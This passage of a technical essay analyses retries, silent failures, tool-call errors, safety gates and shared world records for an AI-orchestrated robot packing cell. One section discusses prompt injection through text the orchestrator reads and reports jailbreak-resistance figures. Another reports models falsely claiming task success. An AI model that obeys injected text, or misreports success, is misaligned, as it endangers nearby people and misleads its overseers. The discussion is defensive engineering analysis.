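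Restoring the scene is unreliable. Li and colleagues trained a reverse skill for each forward skill, such as taking the primer back out of the drawer, so that the robot could practise without a person resetting the table. The reverse skills worked in only 36 to 43 of 50 trials, even though the team had designed them to be easier than the forward skills. Early in training, a person often had to help after degrading failures. The team later added dedicated recovery skills that the robot could use without help.

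### What an extra attempt adds

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 80% per attempt, two attempts reach 96% and three reach 99.2%.

Suppose instead that the arm always grasps four bearings in five and can never grasp the fifth, because that one is coated in oil. Its success rate on the first attempt is still 80%, but it stays at 80% no matter how many times the arm tries again. A test that records only first attempts can't distinguish this arm from the other one.

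A real cell is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of bearings are impossible to grasp and the arm picks up each of the others on 80% of attempts. A first attempt then succeeds 76% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a second attempt after one failure succeeds 63% of the time, a third after two failures 35%, and a fourth after three failures 11%. The rate falls because a bearing that is still on the bench after several failures is more likely to be an oily one, not because the arm has become worse.

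In one small experiment, attempts looked independent of each other. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a home-built arm that repeatedly moved a cube into a tray and out again for 51 minutes. Placing the cube succeeded 8 times in 13 straight after a failed attempt, compared with 28 in 47 across all attempts. With only 13 cases, the true rate after a failure could be anywhere from about 36% to 82%. The arm also returned to a fixed starting pose between attempts. Before the designers added that movement, the placing skill failed all five times in the loop, because each attempt began wherever the last had ended.

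Retries helped less in *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which had general models directly control simulated arms on 22 tasks. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 34% of subtasks on the first try, 43% within two tries and 50% after five or more. If each try had an independent 34% chance of success, it would have completed 56% after two tries and 87% after five. Failed retries explain only part of this gap, because the figures include subtasks that the model never reached, and a model doesn't retry a subtask that it has assessed as complete.

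Whether a retry helped also depended on the kind of failure. When Astra had the right approach but narrowly missed, its next try worked 33% of the time with an interactive three-dimensional view of the scene, and 26% with plain colour and depth images. Further tries barely helped when a model had misunderstood the scene. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, repeated a wrong approach on 76% of its retries and recovered from one only 2% of the time.

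*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a similar problem in a stacking task where a coding agent wrote and revised the robot's control program. The agent added an automatic retry for missed grasps. The retry ran in about 20% of trials but did not raise the success rate, because it reused the offset from the missed attempt. Varying the offset improved the grasp but also shifted where the arm put the cube by 1.5 cm, so more placements failed until the agent separated the grasp and placement settings.

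*Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) sensibly instructs its robot agent to use what it observed to change the next attempt, and to avoid repeating an unchanged action after the same rejection. For the packing arm, repeating the same grasp once after a clean miss seems reasonable. After that, the grasp point, the angle or the camera view should change.

### When the robot misses its own failures

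So far, the calculations have assumed that the robot notices every failure. Let *m* be the share of failures that the success detector misses. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- It succeeds, with probability *p*, and the robot moves on.
- It fails and the detector misses the failure, with probability (1 − *p*)*m*. The robot moves on and leaves a silent failure behind.
- It fails and the detector notices, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*). The robot tries again from the same position.

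If *S* is the chance that the step ends in real success, then *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*S*. Solving for *S* gives *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

If each attempt at a step succeeds 80% of the time (*p*) and the detector misses 10% of failures (*m*), unlimited retries end in real success 97.6% of the time. Over 20 independent steps, the chance that every step really succeeded is about 61%. In the other 39% of runs, the task is recorded as complete even though at least one step was not done. If the detector misses 3 failures in 18, as RoboMonitor did in its real packing cell, the chance that all 20 steps succeeded falls to 44%.

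The formula assumes that *p* and *m* stay the same on every attempt, that attempts are independent, that the detector never rejects a good step, and that a failure leaves the scene unchanged. Real cells will break all four to some degree. For example, a reflection that misleads the detector on every attempt will tend to cause the same mistake each time.

The table shows what happens when the system limits the number of attempts and then calls a person. The last column is for a bearing that the arm can never grasp.

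| Attempts allowed | Really packed | Silent failure | Sent to a person | Ungraspable bearing recorded as packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 19% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% | 100%, eventually |

Almost all the benefit of retrying an ordinary bearing comes from the second and third attempts. If the bearing can't be grasped, every extra attempt gives the detector another chance to report success wrongly, and without a limit on attempts the robot stops only when that happens.

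Improving detection helps more here than improving the arm. Raising *p* from 80% to 90% would raise the 20-step figure from 61% to 80%. With *p* still at 80%, adding a scale that missed 5% of empty slots, independently of the camera, would cut *m* from 10% to 0.5% and raise the figure to about 98%.

The models in *RoboARCade* wrongly claimed success on 24% (Astra) to 39% (Claude Opus 5) of the subtasks they attempted. Showing Astra a recording of a successful run raised its average score on five tasks from 53.5% to 73.0% but did not make it better at recognising failure. The number of trials that ended in a false claim stayed at 12 out of 50.

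### What a failed attempt leaves behind

When a robot arm reaches for a bearing a second time, the first attempt may already have moved it. By comparison, a program can reread a parts list without changing it, although repeating other software requests can have effects. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes how failures shift or rotate objects and change what supports them, so the robot can't reuse its earlier approach. A failure can also leave the gripper twisted or near the limit of its reach, and the robot then has to restore its own position before it can deal with the object.

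A failed attempt can change things in ways the robot can't reverse. In Telrandhe and Sharma's experiment, the arm sometimes knocked the cube out of reach, and in one case a person needed 130 seconds to fix this. Spilled oil, a cracked casing or a stripped thread would be worse, because a person couldn't reverse those either. Repeated attempts also wear the robot's joints, even when each one looks harmless.

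Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that cancelling a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. A robot that gives up while carrying a full container still has to put it down safely, so robots need a plan for giving up as well as for retrying.

Most robot tests can't detect harm of this kind, because they record only whether the robot reached the goal. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation that also tracks damage across 32 household tasks. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health score of 100. At each moment, the software calculates a load from the contact forces. If the load exceeds the threshold for that part of the object, the score falls in proportion to the excess and never recovers. Heat and liquids can reduce the score in a similar way.

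Under this model, increasing the force with each retry is especially harmful. Suppose a bearing tolerates a load of 40 newtons. Three pushes at 35 newtons cause no damage. A push at 60 newtons does, and an equally long push at 80 newtons causes twice as much, although the force is only a third higher. A robot that presses harder after each failure may finally seat the bearing but ruin it, and a camera check would record a success.

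The models completed tasks far more often than they completed them safely. GR00T, an action model from NVIDIA, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, but without damage in only 8%. Another model, trained to wipe a countertop, completed the task in every run, but safely in only 35%.

The percentages depend on damage thresholds that people set by hand for each object, and GR00T had no extra training on these tasks. Balaji and colleagues also measured whole runs, so their results don't show how much harm came from repeated attempts. A small test on a real arm suggests that the simulated damage reflects physical risk. The team trained one policy only on demonstrations with little simulated damage, and another on demonstrations collected without a damage display. The policies shelved a cereal box among fragile objects and poured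 water near a laptop, with 20 trials each. The policy trained on low-damage demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for the other, and they completed similar shares of the tasks (75% and 70%).

### A retry budget for the packing arm

A limit on attempts is easy to get wrong because several layers can retry. For example, the action model might try a grasp three times per instruction, and the orchestrator might send the instruction three times under each plan and replan twice. The gripper could then close on the same bearing 27 times without any layer exceeding a limit of three. The limit should therefore count physical events, such as the gripper closing on a part, and the count should continue when the plan changes.

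Here is one possible budget. The numbers are illustrative, and engineers would have to set them from trials in their own cell.

| What the system counts | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on one bearing, by any layer | 3 | Put the bearing aside and call the supervisor |
| Identical attempts | 2, and only after a clean miss | Change the grasp, angle or view |
| Failed recovery goals for one problem | 2 | Replan, without resetting the other counts |
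| Time spent on one slot | 90 seconds | Call the supervisor |
| Pressing force | The same ceiling on every attempt | Stop pressing and back away |
| Parts dropped out of view | 1 | Call the supervisor before moving again |

Before each new attempt, the arm should move out of the camera's view so that the orchestrator can take a new picture of the slot and the bearing. The orchestrator should then record the likely cause of the failure and what it will do differently. If the picture is unclear, getting another view is more useful than trying another grasp.

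The robot should stop retrying at once, even if it has attempts left, when it finds a problem such as visible damage, a spill, or conflicting scale and camera readings about whether the bearing is in the tray. The arm should then put down whatever it is holding, if it can do so safely, and wait, so that the supervisor doesn't have to deal with a held part as well as the original problem.

### The cost of stopping too early

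Calling a person after every failure would be cautious, but it would take a lot of the supervisor's time. In the earlier table, the supervisor handles 180 of every 1,000 steps when the limit is one attempt, and about six when the limit is three. If each call takes a minute, the supervisor spends three hours on calls instead of about six minutes.

Telrandhe and Sharma compared a rule that kept trying while the cube was within reach with one that called for help after two failures in a row. The stricter rule saved no robot time and roughly doubled the calls for help per success, from 0.14 to 0.29. The comparison shows that limiting retries has little benefit when a retry is as likely to work as any other attempt. It can't establish that such limits are bad in general, because it covered only five sessions and most of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

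They also propose setting the limit by weighing robot time against human time. In their cell, each success took about 50 seconds of robot time, and each requested reset took 8.8 seconds of a person's time. If a second of each is valued equally, asking for help is worthwhile only when a reset would raise the chance of success by at least about 17 percentage points. When they replayed their records, they found that a robot following this rule would not have asked for help at any of the ten decision points.

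The same rule gives a different answer for the oily bearings. A fresh bearing has a 76% chance of success. After one failure, the current bearing's chance is 63%, which is 13 points lower, so the arm should try again. After two failures, the gap is 41 points and the supervisor should replace the bearing. If the supervisor's time is worth four times the robot's, the threshold rises to about 70 points, and even three failures wouldn't justify a call.

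Some developers prefer more persistence. *Learning from Physical Experience* instructs its agent not to give up because of a single missed grasp or the effort it has already made. Within its limit on calls, the agent must continue as long as a safe and feasible strategy remains. That suits a task where the object has no substitute. If the object is a bearing that takes up less than a minute of the arm's time, the cell would do better to put it aside and pick up another.

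The cost rule leaves out both damage and silent failures. This may not matter much for a cheap bearing in an open tray. But if a part can crack, or the detector often fails to notice that it is missing, the force ceiling and the limit on attempts should apply even when the cost rule favours another try.

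## What goes wrong when a robot calls outside tools?

The packing cell's retry budget counts arm movements, but the orchestrator also sends requests to software, and repeating some of those can do harm too. The orchestrator's tool calls all have the same form, so one that looks up a part number may differ by only a word or two from one that swings the arm across the bench.

### Reading, recording and moving

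What a tool does determines how carefully a developer should check each call and what the robot should do when it gets no answer.

| Effect | Example in the packing cell | Result of a wrong call | If no reply arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads information | Look up the parts list for tray 14 | The orchestrator plans from a wrong answer | Send the request again |
| Changes a record | Reserve a bearing | People and robots act on a false record | Check the status, or repeat with the same request number |
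| Moves a machine | Place the bearing in slot 3 | A collision, or a dropped or damaged part | Confirm that the arm has stopped, then look at the scene |

A tool's name is a poor guide to its effect. A function called "check slot" might only read the latest camera frame, or it might swing the arm aside to clear the view. "Get next part" sounds like a lookup but may also remove the part from a queue. Developers should label each tool by the strongest effect it can have and keep the label in the program that runs the calls, where the model can't change it.

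### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

Some mistakes produce an error at once. If the cell's shelves are labelled with letters and the orchestrator requests "shelf 3", the navigation service can reject the call. Mistakes that form a valid request are harder to catch. If the orchestrator requests shelf D when the bearing is on shelf C, the service will correctly report that the mobile robot has arrived at shelf D. Unit errors can also form valid requests. If the arm's function takes centimetres and the orchestrator supplies millimetres, an instruction to lower the gripper by 5 mm lowers it by 5 cm, and the gripper hits the bench.

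The right tool may also not exist. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tests whether software agents recognise this. Each model is instructed to assess, before it starts, whether the available tools can complete the task. If a necessary tool is missing, the model must reply "STOP" and name what is missing. It must not substitute its own knowledge or unrelated tools.

A robot needs the same prohibition. Suppose a customer wants the bolts in tray 14 tightened to a set torque, but the cell has no tool to measure it. The orchestrator could have the gripper twist each bolt until it looks tight. A success detector that judges from pictures would probably accept the result, even though nobody would know the torque.

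### Outdated and late answers

A tool's correct answer can become wrong before the robot uses it. At 9:00, the inventory system might report one bearing left on shelf C. If a technician takes it at 9:02 without scanning it, the mobile robot finds an empty shelf at 9:05, and asking the system again would produce the same wrong answer. The robot has to report what it saw so that someone can correct the record.

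How old an answer can acceptably be depends on its use. A parts list from an hour ago is usually fine, but a picture showing that nobody is near the arm may be useless after a second. Each answer should therefore include the time of the underlying observation, not just the time the reply arrived, because a database can quickly return an old observation.

Delay matters most while a robot is moving. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the new action model that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 as the company's most capable. The model runs on cloud servers, which delays command processing, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Google also has an action model that runs on the robot itself, which Parada described in July as a way to work without network delay or an internet connection. That helps with the arm's movements, but an orchestrator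 in the cloud can still respond late.

Hansen and Xu treat sub-second responses as necessary for operating robots safely, but a robot can still move too far during a sub-second delay for its command to match its position. If a mobile robot travels at one metre a second and receives a command 0.8 seconds after the camera frame it was based on, the robot is already 80 centimetres past where the camera took the picture.

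Average delay can also hide occasional long delays. If one call in 100 takes more than five seconds, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such delay in a task with 200 calls is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so a developer has to plan for slow calls as a normal event.

One precaution is to give each movement command an expiry time, after which the robot's controller discards it. Another is to label each query and its reply with the same number. The orchestrator might check whether an aisle is clear, get no reply, and check again a minute later. If the first reply then arrives without a number, the orchestrator could treat it as the reply to the second query and send the robot into an aisle where someone is now standing.

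### A lost reply and two bearings

A timeout means only that no reply arrived within the limit. The orchestrator cannot determine from it whether the request never reached the other system, the system is still working on it, or the system finished and the network dropped the reply.

Suppose the inventory system has ten bearings available, and the orchestrator requests one for tray 14.

| Event | Bearings available | Reserved for tray 14 | Reply received by the orchestrator |
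|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 10 | 0 | None |
| The inventory system processes the request, but the network drops the reply | 9 | 1 | None |
| The orchestrator times out and repeats the request | 8 | 2 | One confirmation |

Both requests succeeded, so neither system reports an error. The mobile robot may now bring two bearings for a tray that has room for one. If it brings only one, the other stays on the shelf, reserved but never used, and a later tray may be delayed for lack of a bearing that is in stock.

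Such errors add up even on a good network. If the cell makes 2,000 reservations a day and loses one reply in 1,000, repeating every unanswered request would create about two false reservations a day. A rule against repeating requests would avoid those but leave some trays without parts, because sometimes the request itself is lost.

A unique request number solves most of the problem. Before sending the request, the program around the orchestrator creates a number for the reservation and saves it. The inventory system stores the number with the result. If a second request arrives with the same number, the system returns the stored result without changing the stock again. Software engineers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

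The number has to identify the intended reservation, because if each message had its own number, a repeated request would look new. A language model may respond to a timeout by writing a new call or changing its plan, and if it makes up a new number each time, the repeat will not be recognized. The surrounding program should therefore assign the numbers, perhaps by linking each one to a tray and slot, and should keep them when the orchestrator replans or restarts.

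The inventory system must also save the number and change the stock as a single operation, because a crash between the two could still cause a duplicate. It should reject a repeated number if the arguments have changed, such as two bearings instead of one. It must keep old numbers for longer than any request could plausibly be delayed.

Many older inventory systems don't accept request numbers. With those, the orchestrator can check which reservations exist for tray 14 before it repeats a request. This prevents the duplicate in the table, but it can fail if the original request is still on its way. The orchestrator finds no reservation and sends a second request, and then both arrive. A rule in the inventory system that allows only one reservation per slot would prevent the second reservation.

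### Why a movement needs a fresh look

Now suppose the lost reply concerns a movement. The orchestrator has told the arm to place the bearing in slot 3, and no result comes back. A request number is still useful, because the arm's controller can use it to avoid running the same command twice. But a stored reply of "finished" shows only that the arm completed its motion. The bearing might have slipped on the way, or a person might have moved the tray since.

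The arm could also have stopped halfway, with the bearing in the air. The orchestrator should first confirm with the controller that the arm is no longer moving, then get a new picture and weight reading. If the bearing is in the slot, there is nothing to repeat. If it's still in the gripper, the arm can continue. If it's on the bench, the arm needs to grasp it again, and if it's missing, the orchestrator should call the supervisor.

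The wording of a command also affects how dangerous a repeat would be. "Move 10 centimetres to the left" moves the arm 20 centimetres if it runs twice. "Move to the point above slot 3" ends in the same place either way, although the path there may no longer be clear.

ER 2 waits for the result of an action marked "blocking", so the developer's program has to end the wait if no result comes. The program should then return "outcome unknown" rather than "failed", because a report of failure could prompt the orchestrator to try again.

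### Checks before a call runs

A developer can put a gate between the orchestrator and its tools. The gate is software that examines each call and can refuse it. Four kinds of check are common, and each misses different problems.

| Check | Example rule | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument limits | Lower the gripper by at most 2 cm per call | The mistake with units | A real but wrong shelf |
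| Permissions | This orchestrator may reserve parts but not edit stock totals | A call outside its job | A harmful call within its job |
| Written preconditions | Slot 3 is empty, the gripper holds one bearing, and the picture is under a second old | A second bearing in a full slot | A hazard that nobody wrote down |
| Separate safety model | Compare the proposed movement with the current picture | A reach across an open cup of solvent | A hazard that it misjudges or can't see |

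Checks on argument limits and permissions take little computation and behave predictably, and tests can cover them thoroughly. A precondition check can pass wrongly if it relies on bad information, such as a scene record that lists slot 3 as empty when it is occupied. A precondition can also become false after the gate has approved the call, so safety-critical conditions need checking throughout the movement. When the gate can't establish whether a condition holds, it should refuse a movement, though it could still allow a lookup.

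A separate model can notice hazards that no engineer listed. Like a separate success detector, it helps most when it uses evidence that the orchestrator doesn't use, such as images from a camera on the other side of the bench.

Google's latest action model includes a related safeguard, which reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot acts and steers it away from hazards. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports the company's own finding that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. If the measure counts only tasks that the robot finished safely, it is sensible, because a robot that stopped at every possible hazard would score badly. But the figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 43% relative increase could mean a rise from 20% to 29% or from 65% to 93%. The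 figures also don't show how often the safeguard interrupted a safe movement.

Wrongly blocked calls matter because a task contains so many calls. Suppose packing a tray takes 40 calls, and a safety model wrongly blocks 2% of good calls, with each error independent of the others. At least one good call would be blocked in 55% of trays. If only six of the 40 calls move a machine, and the safety model checks only those six, the figure falls to 11%. Simple rules can cover the other 34 calls.

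*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test for software agents that carry out long tasks with tools, counts unnecessary refusals as errors. Fixed policy and authorisation checks decide whether a refusal was correct where they can. A language model classifies the remaining cases as justified refusal, over-refusal or no refusal. Unsafe actions are judged separately, and each finding must cite the step where the action happened. A gate for the packing cell needs counts of both over-refusals and unsafe actions, because a low number of unsafe actions may only mean that the gate refuses too much.

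### ASIMOV-Agentic

Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of this kind for robots, together with ER 2. It measures how well a model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that the model must enforce safety constraints and monitor its surroundings while it directs an action model.

The two announcements describe the refusal test slightly differently. Parada writes of unsafe tool calls "from a VLA", which suggests that the orchestrator vetoes requests from the action model. Hansen and Xu describe the model as the orchestrator of an action model, which suggests that it must avoid sending unsafe instructions to that model. The difference matters for the packing cell because an orchestrator that declines to start a dangerous movement might still approve one that another component proposes.

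Neither announcement gives a score for ASIMOV-Agentic or explains how Google grades the answers. Both refer readers to a separate safety technical report, as does Google DeepMind's model card. The safety gains that Hansen and Xu report come from two other tests, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting nearby people. Those gains don't show how safely a model performs agentic tasks, because it can detect a person correctly and still fail to cancel the movement.

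As with failure detection, a fair test must report both the impossible tasks a model misses and the feasible ones it wrongly calls impossible. Otherwise, a model that declares every task impossible would look good. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* counts a task as judged infeasible when the model's final answer contains "STOP" or an equivalent phrase. That works where feasibility means having the right tool. But a robot may have the right tool and still be unable to do the job because the bearing is out of reach or too heavy, and sometimes it can only find out by trying.

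Requests for help also need two counts, one for the times the model should have asked but didn't and one for the times it asked unnecessarily. The right balance between the two depends on the supervisor's workload.

### Instructions from people who shouldn't be giving them

The bad calls described so far were all accidental, but someone might also try to cause one deliberately. The orchestrator receives text from many sources, including its user, web pages, inventory records, labels in the camera's view and other robots. A language model processes all of this text together and may mistake a sentence it was only meant to read for an instruction.

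The main defence is to base a call's permissions on who requested it. A robot may read a crate's label to learn what is inside, but nothing written there should be able to change the arm's speed limit or cancel a precondition. The gate can enforce this if its limits and permissions are kept outside the model and it ignores the model's explanation for a call. A safety model that reads the same text as the orchestrator gives weaker protection, because the text might mislead both.

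In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open test of whether a jailbreak, a request worded to get around a model's rules, can lead a robot to do something unsafe. Press reports give two different pairs of results for ER 2 and Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model from Google. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also disputes what one pair measures.

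| Report | Argon | ER 2 | What the figures measure, according to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% | Resistance on ASIMOV-Jailbreak |
| EconoTimes | 99.5% | 82% | Jailbreak resistance, which Google did not identify as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score |
| UA.News, relaying Ars Technica | 98.8% | 73.5% | Safety rate against jailbreak attempts, alongside a dataset of 1,500 prompts |

The reports don't make clear whether the two pairs of figures come from different tests or from two ways of scoring the same one, so neither pair is safe to quote as the ASIMOV-Jailbreak result without that caveat. Both pairs show a gap of roughly the same size in the same direction. Across the two pairs, about one in six to one in four attempts got past ER 2, and about one in 100 or fewer got past Argon. Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified its figures.

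It's also unclear how far Argon's score applies to a working robot. Infobae describes Argon as the model that supervises the robot's decisions, whereas EconoTimes reports that Google described it as a simulation engine used in development. If Argon isn't running while the robot works, its resistance doesn't protect people nearby. For developers who use ER 2, that model's own score is the better one to plan around.

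Even at 98.8%, a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, there would be about a 70% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that resists one disguise will often resist similar ones. Still, the packing cell should count refused requests and alert the supervisor after a few from the same source.

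Some harmful requests would pass every safety check. For example, a false message could cause the orchestrator to reserve all ten bearings for tray 14. This is within the orchestrator's permissions and endangers nobody, but it would stop work on every other tray that needs a bearing. The parts list gives tray 14 only one bearing, so a limit based on that list would block the reservation of the other nine.

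## What goes wrong when robots share one description of the world?

A false entry in the scene record can spread further than a false reservation for ten bearings, because the orchestrator, the mobile robot and the arm all plan from the record and add to it. The false reservation affects one system, and staff already check that system's totals.

### What an entry holds

Another robot can't safely act on an entry that gives only an object and its position. A fuller entry for the packing cell might look like this.

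| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Bearing B-27 | Keeps similar parts apart |
| Place | Left bin, 12 cm from the front edge | Gives the arm a target |
| Status | Waiting for the arm | Shows what remains to be done |
| Task owner | Fixed arm, until 10:05 | Stops two robots from doing the same job |
| Time | Seen 10:02:10, received 10:02:11 | Shows how old the observation is |
| Confidence | 90% | Shows when a second look is worthwhile |
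| Provenance | Mobile robot, front camera, detector version 4 | Shows which entries share a source |
| Version | 7 | Reveals that another robot has changed the entry |

Research systems store different selections of these. In *InstAgent* (2026), a shared entry contains an image, a caption, the time, and the identity and position of the robot that took the picture, so a planner can examine the original evidence. *From Raw Data to Shared 3D Semantics* (Xue, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each object an identifier, a label, a position, an orientation, a confidence score and a status, such as claimed, carried or delivered. These entries contain much less data, but they don't include a picture that a robot could check if it doubted one of them.

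Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) propose in *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* that teams also share a ledger of commitments, progress, failures and reassignments. Each robot would still handle its own sensing, movement and safety checks, as in the packing cell.

### Central, copied and message-based records

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central | All robots read and write one database | A fault there affects the whole team |
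| Copied | Each robot keeps a full copy, and software synchronises the copies | The copies can differ after a network gap |
| Message-based | Each robot builds its own table from the messages it receives | A lost message leaves a gap that nobody may notice |

Multi-robot mapping researchers have long dealt with copies that disagree. In *riMESA* (2026), each robot keeps extra variables for every quantity it shares with another robot. The method, consensus ADMM, uses these variables to penalise disagreement and gradually bring the robots' estimates together. This works for positions, because two estimates can settle on a value in between, but not for a tray that one robot has marked complete and another incomplete.

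In Xue and colleagues' system, a robot broadcasts an update only when it finds a new object, an object's estimated position or orientation changes noticeably, a status changes or the layout looks different. In a simulation with six robots on a congested network, sending these updates instead of raw sensor data cut traffic from 858.6 to 4.0 megabits and the team's finishing time from 1,054 steps to 281. With four robots, the time fell only from 370 steps to 324, so compact updates seem to save time mainly when the network is overloaded.

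### A three-robot team on real hardware

*A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, describes a system for real robot teams. A planning agent splits the instruction into subtasks, works out which must wait for others, and assigns each to a robot. Each robot has a manipulation agent that chooses its movements and a verification agent that compares pictures from before and after each operation. The robot's own agents try to fix problems such as a slipped grasp, but if an object is out of reach, the planning agent can send another robot.

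The team tested three tasks that need more than one robot.

| Task | Division of work | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Basket shelving | A single arm fills a basket, and a two-armed mobile robot carries it to a shelf | 12 |
| Collaborative pouring | The mobile robot brings a bowl to a two-armed desktop robot, which pours water into it | 11 |
| Food preparation | The desktop robot pours water while the single arm loads a plate, then the mobile robot delivers the plate | 10 |

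In total, the system succeeded in 33 of 60 trials, or 55%. It succeeded in 39 of 60 trials on three single-robot tasks, but those tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of teamwork. In another test of basket shelving, the researchers put an object beyond the single arm's reach. The system identified 90% of the failures and found a new plan each time, but it completed only 40% of the runs.

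He and colleagues classified all 48 failures in the six main tests. About 60% came from choosing the wrong point on an object, such as the wrong part of a cup to grasp. The classification has no category for failed handoffs or for robots stuck waiting, so it can't show how often either occurred.

### RoboOS-NeXT

*RoboOS-NeXT* (Tan, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around one shared memory with three parts. A map of the scene lists objects and their relations. A log, which robots can add to but not alter, records changes, task progress and tool calls. A profile of each robot lists its skills, battery level and availability, which the robot updates at regular intervals.

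Most of the results come from a mock setting that leaves out physical uncertainty, and real robots appear only in demonstrations. Going from one wheeled robot to five cut the average task from 34.8 steps to 8.5, but the success rate fell from 76.6% to 69.7%.

The shared memory greatly improved success over long sequences of tasks. On the last of five simple household tasks in a row, the system succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a system with no lasting memory. The shared memory also helped when a robot failed. On single household tasks, taking a robot offline lowered success only from 89.2% to 87.6%, because the system could reassign the work. Success for the system without lasting memory fell from 81.6% to 44.5%.

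The memory also caused failures. Tan and colleagues analysed 53 failures in 200 restaurant trials and attributed 16 (30.2%) to errors in updating the memory or selecting from it. These errors accumulated over long tasks. No part slipped and no arm blocked a camera in the mock setting, so false observations would probably add to these errors in a physical cell.

### How quickly a position goes out of date

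Suppose someone moves a bearing once an hour on average, and is equally likely to move it at any moment. Divide ten minutes into *n* short intervals. The chance of a move in each is about 1/(6*n*), so the chance of no move at all is about (1 − 1/(6*n*))ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−1/6), or about 85%. A position recorded ten minutes ago therefore has about a 15% chance of being wrong, even if it was correct when recorded.

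More generally, the probability that nobody has moved the object since the entry was recorded is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *t* is the age of the entry and *T* is the average time between moves.

| Average time between moves | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 85% | 37% |
| 8 hours | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |
| 1 week | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Small risks add up when a job needs several parts. Tray 14 needs a bearing and five bolts. If each part moves independently once an hour on average, the chance that all six positions are still right ten minutes after they were recorded is e^(−1), or 37%. If the bolts share a box that people move as a unit, only two positions have to be right, and the chance rises to 72%.

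The formula also gives an expiry time, the age at which a robot must look again before it uses an entry. If the cell requires 95% certainty, the position of the bearing that moves about once an hour expires after about three minutes. Requiring 99% cuts that to 36 seconds. Using one expiry time for every entry would waste effort on rechecking the shelves, which hardly ever move.

### Limits of the ageing formula

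The calculation ignores an object's past behaviour, so a mug that has stood on the same desk for months gets the same chance of moving tomorrow as one that arrived this morning. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) describes HiPer, a method that first estimates an object's survival rate from the histories of objects that look similar. The estimate then rises if the object stays put and falls if it keeps moving, and it carries over when the object moves to a new place.

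HiPer builds on an older method called the persistence filter. That filter combines evidence from past observations with a survival curve, which lowers the probability that an object is still there the longer it goes unobserved (*PreSIST*, 2026). HiPer's predictions fitted the outcomes better than the filter's in 116 of 120 simulated sequences. HiPer also doesn't rely on object names, which is sensible because the recognition software in the study identified the exact type of only about a third of the tracked objects.

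*Perpetua* (2025) points out that the persistence filter also treats an object that has vanished as gone for good, though a shared torque wrench may return to its hook every evening. Movements also cluster around events such as shift changes, so an average rate of movement can overstate the chance that an object has moved when the robot checks in the morning and understate it at two in the afternoon.

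The record has to distinguish "looked and saw nothing" from "did not look". Suppose the bearing has an 85% chance of being in the bin and the camera misses one bearing in five. If the camera has a clear view and detects nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 53%. A second, independent look that finds nothing lowers it to 18%. Deleting the entry after one such look would often erase the record of a bearing that is still there. If the bin was outside the camera's view, the picture provides no evidence either way.

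Robots can complete many more tasks when their map is updated. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the robot system DynaMem, which updates its map, completed 70% of pick-and-drop tasks in changing surroundings, compared with 30% for OK-Robot, which used a fixed map. Even DynaMem's map shows a moved object in its old position until a robot sees evidence that the place is empty.

### Two bearings recorded as one

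When a robot reports a bearing, the software must decide whether the record already contains it. Xue and colleagues match a report to an existing entry if the labels agree and the positions are within a set distance. They then average the two positions, giving more weight to the one with higher confidence.

Suppose two bearings lie 4 cm apart and the distance limit for merging reports is 5 cm. If the reports are given equal confidence, the record contains one bearing, halfway between the real ones, and the arm reaches for empty space. A 2 cm limit would keep the bearings separate, but it could also record a single bearing twice if the robots' position estimates differed by 3 cm. No limit works reliably when position errors are about as large as the gaps between objects.

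Such errors happen easily. If the mobile robot's estimate of its own heading is wrong by one degree, it misplaces an object ten metres away by about 17 cm. A printed code on each bearing would avoid this problem, as would recording "slot 3 of tray 14" instead of coordinates. In *riMESA*, the software also records which robot supplied each piece of data and the identifier that robot used, so it does not have to rely on positions alone.

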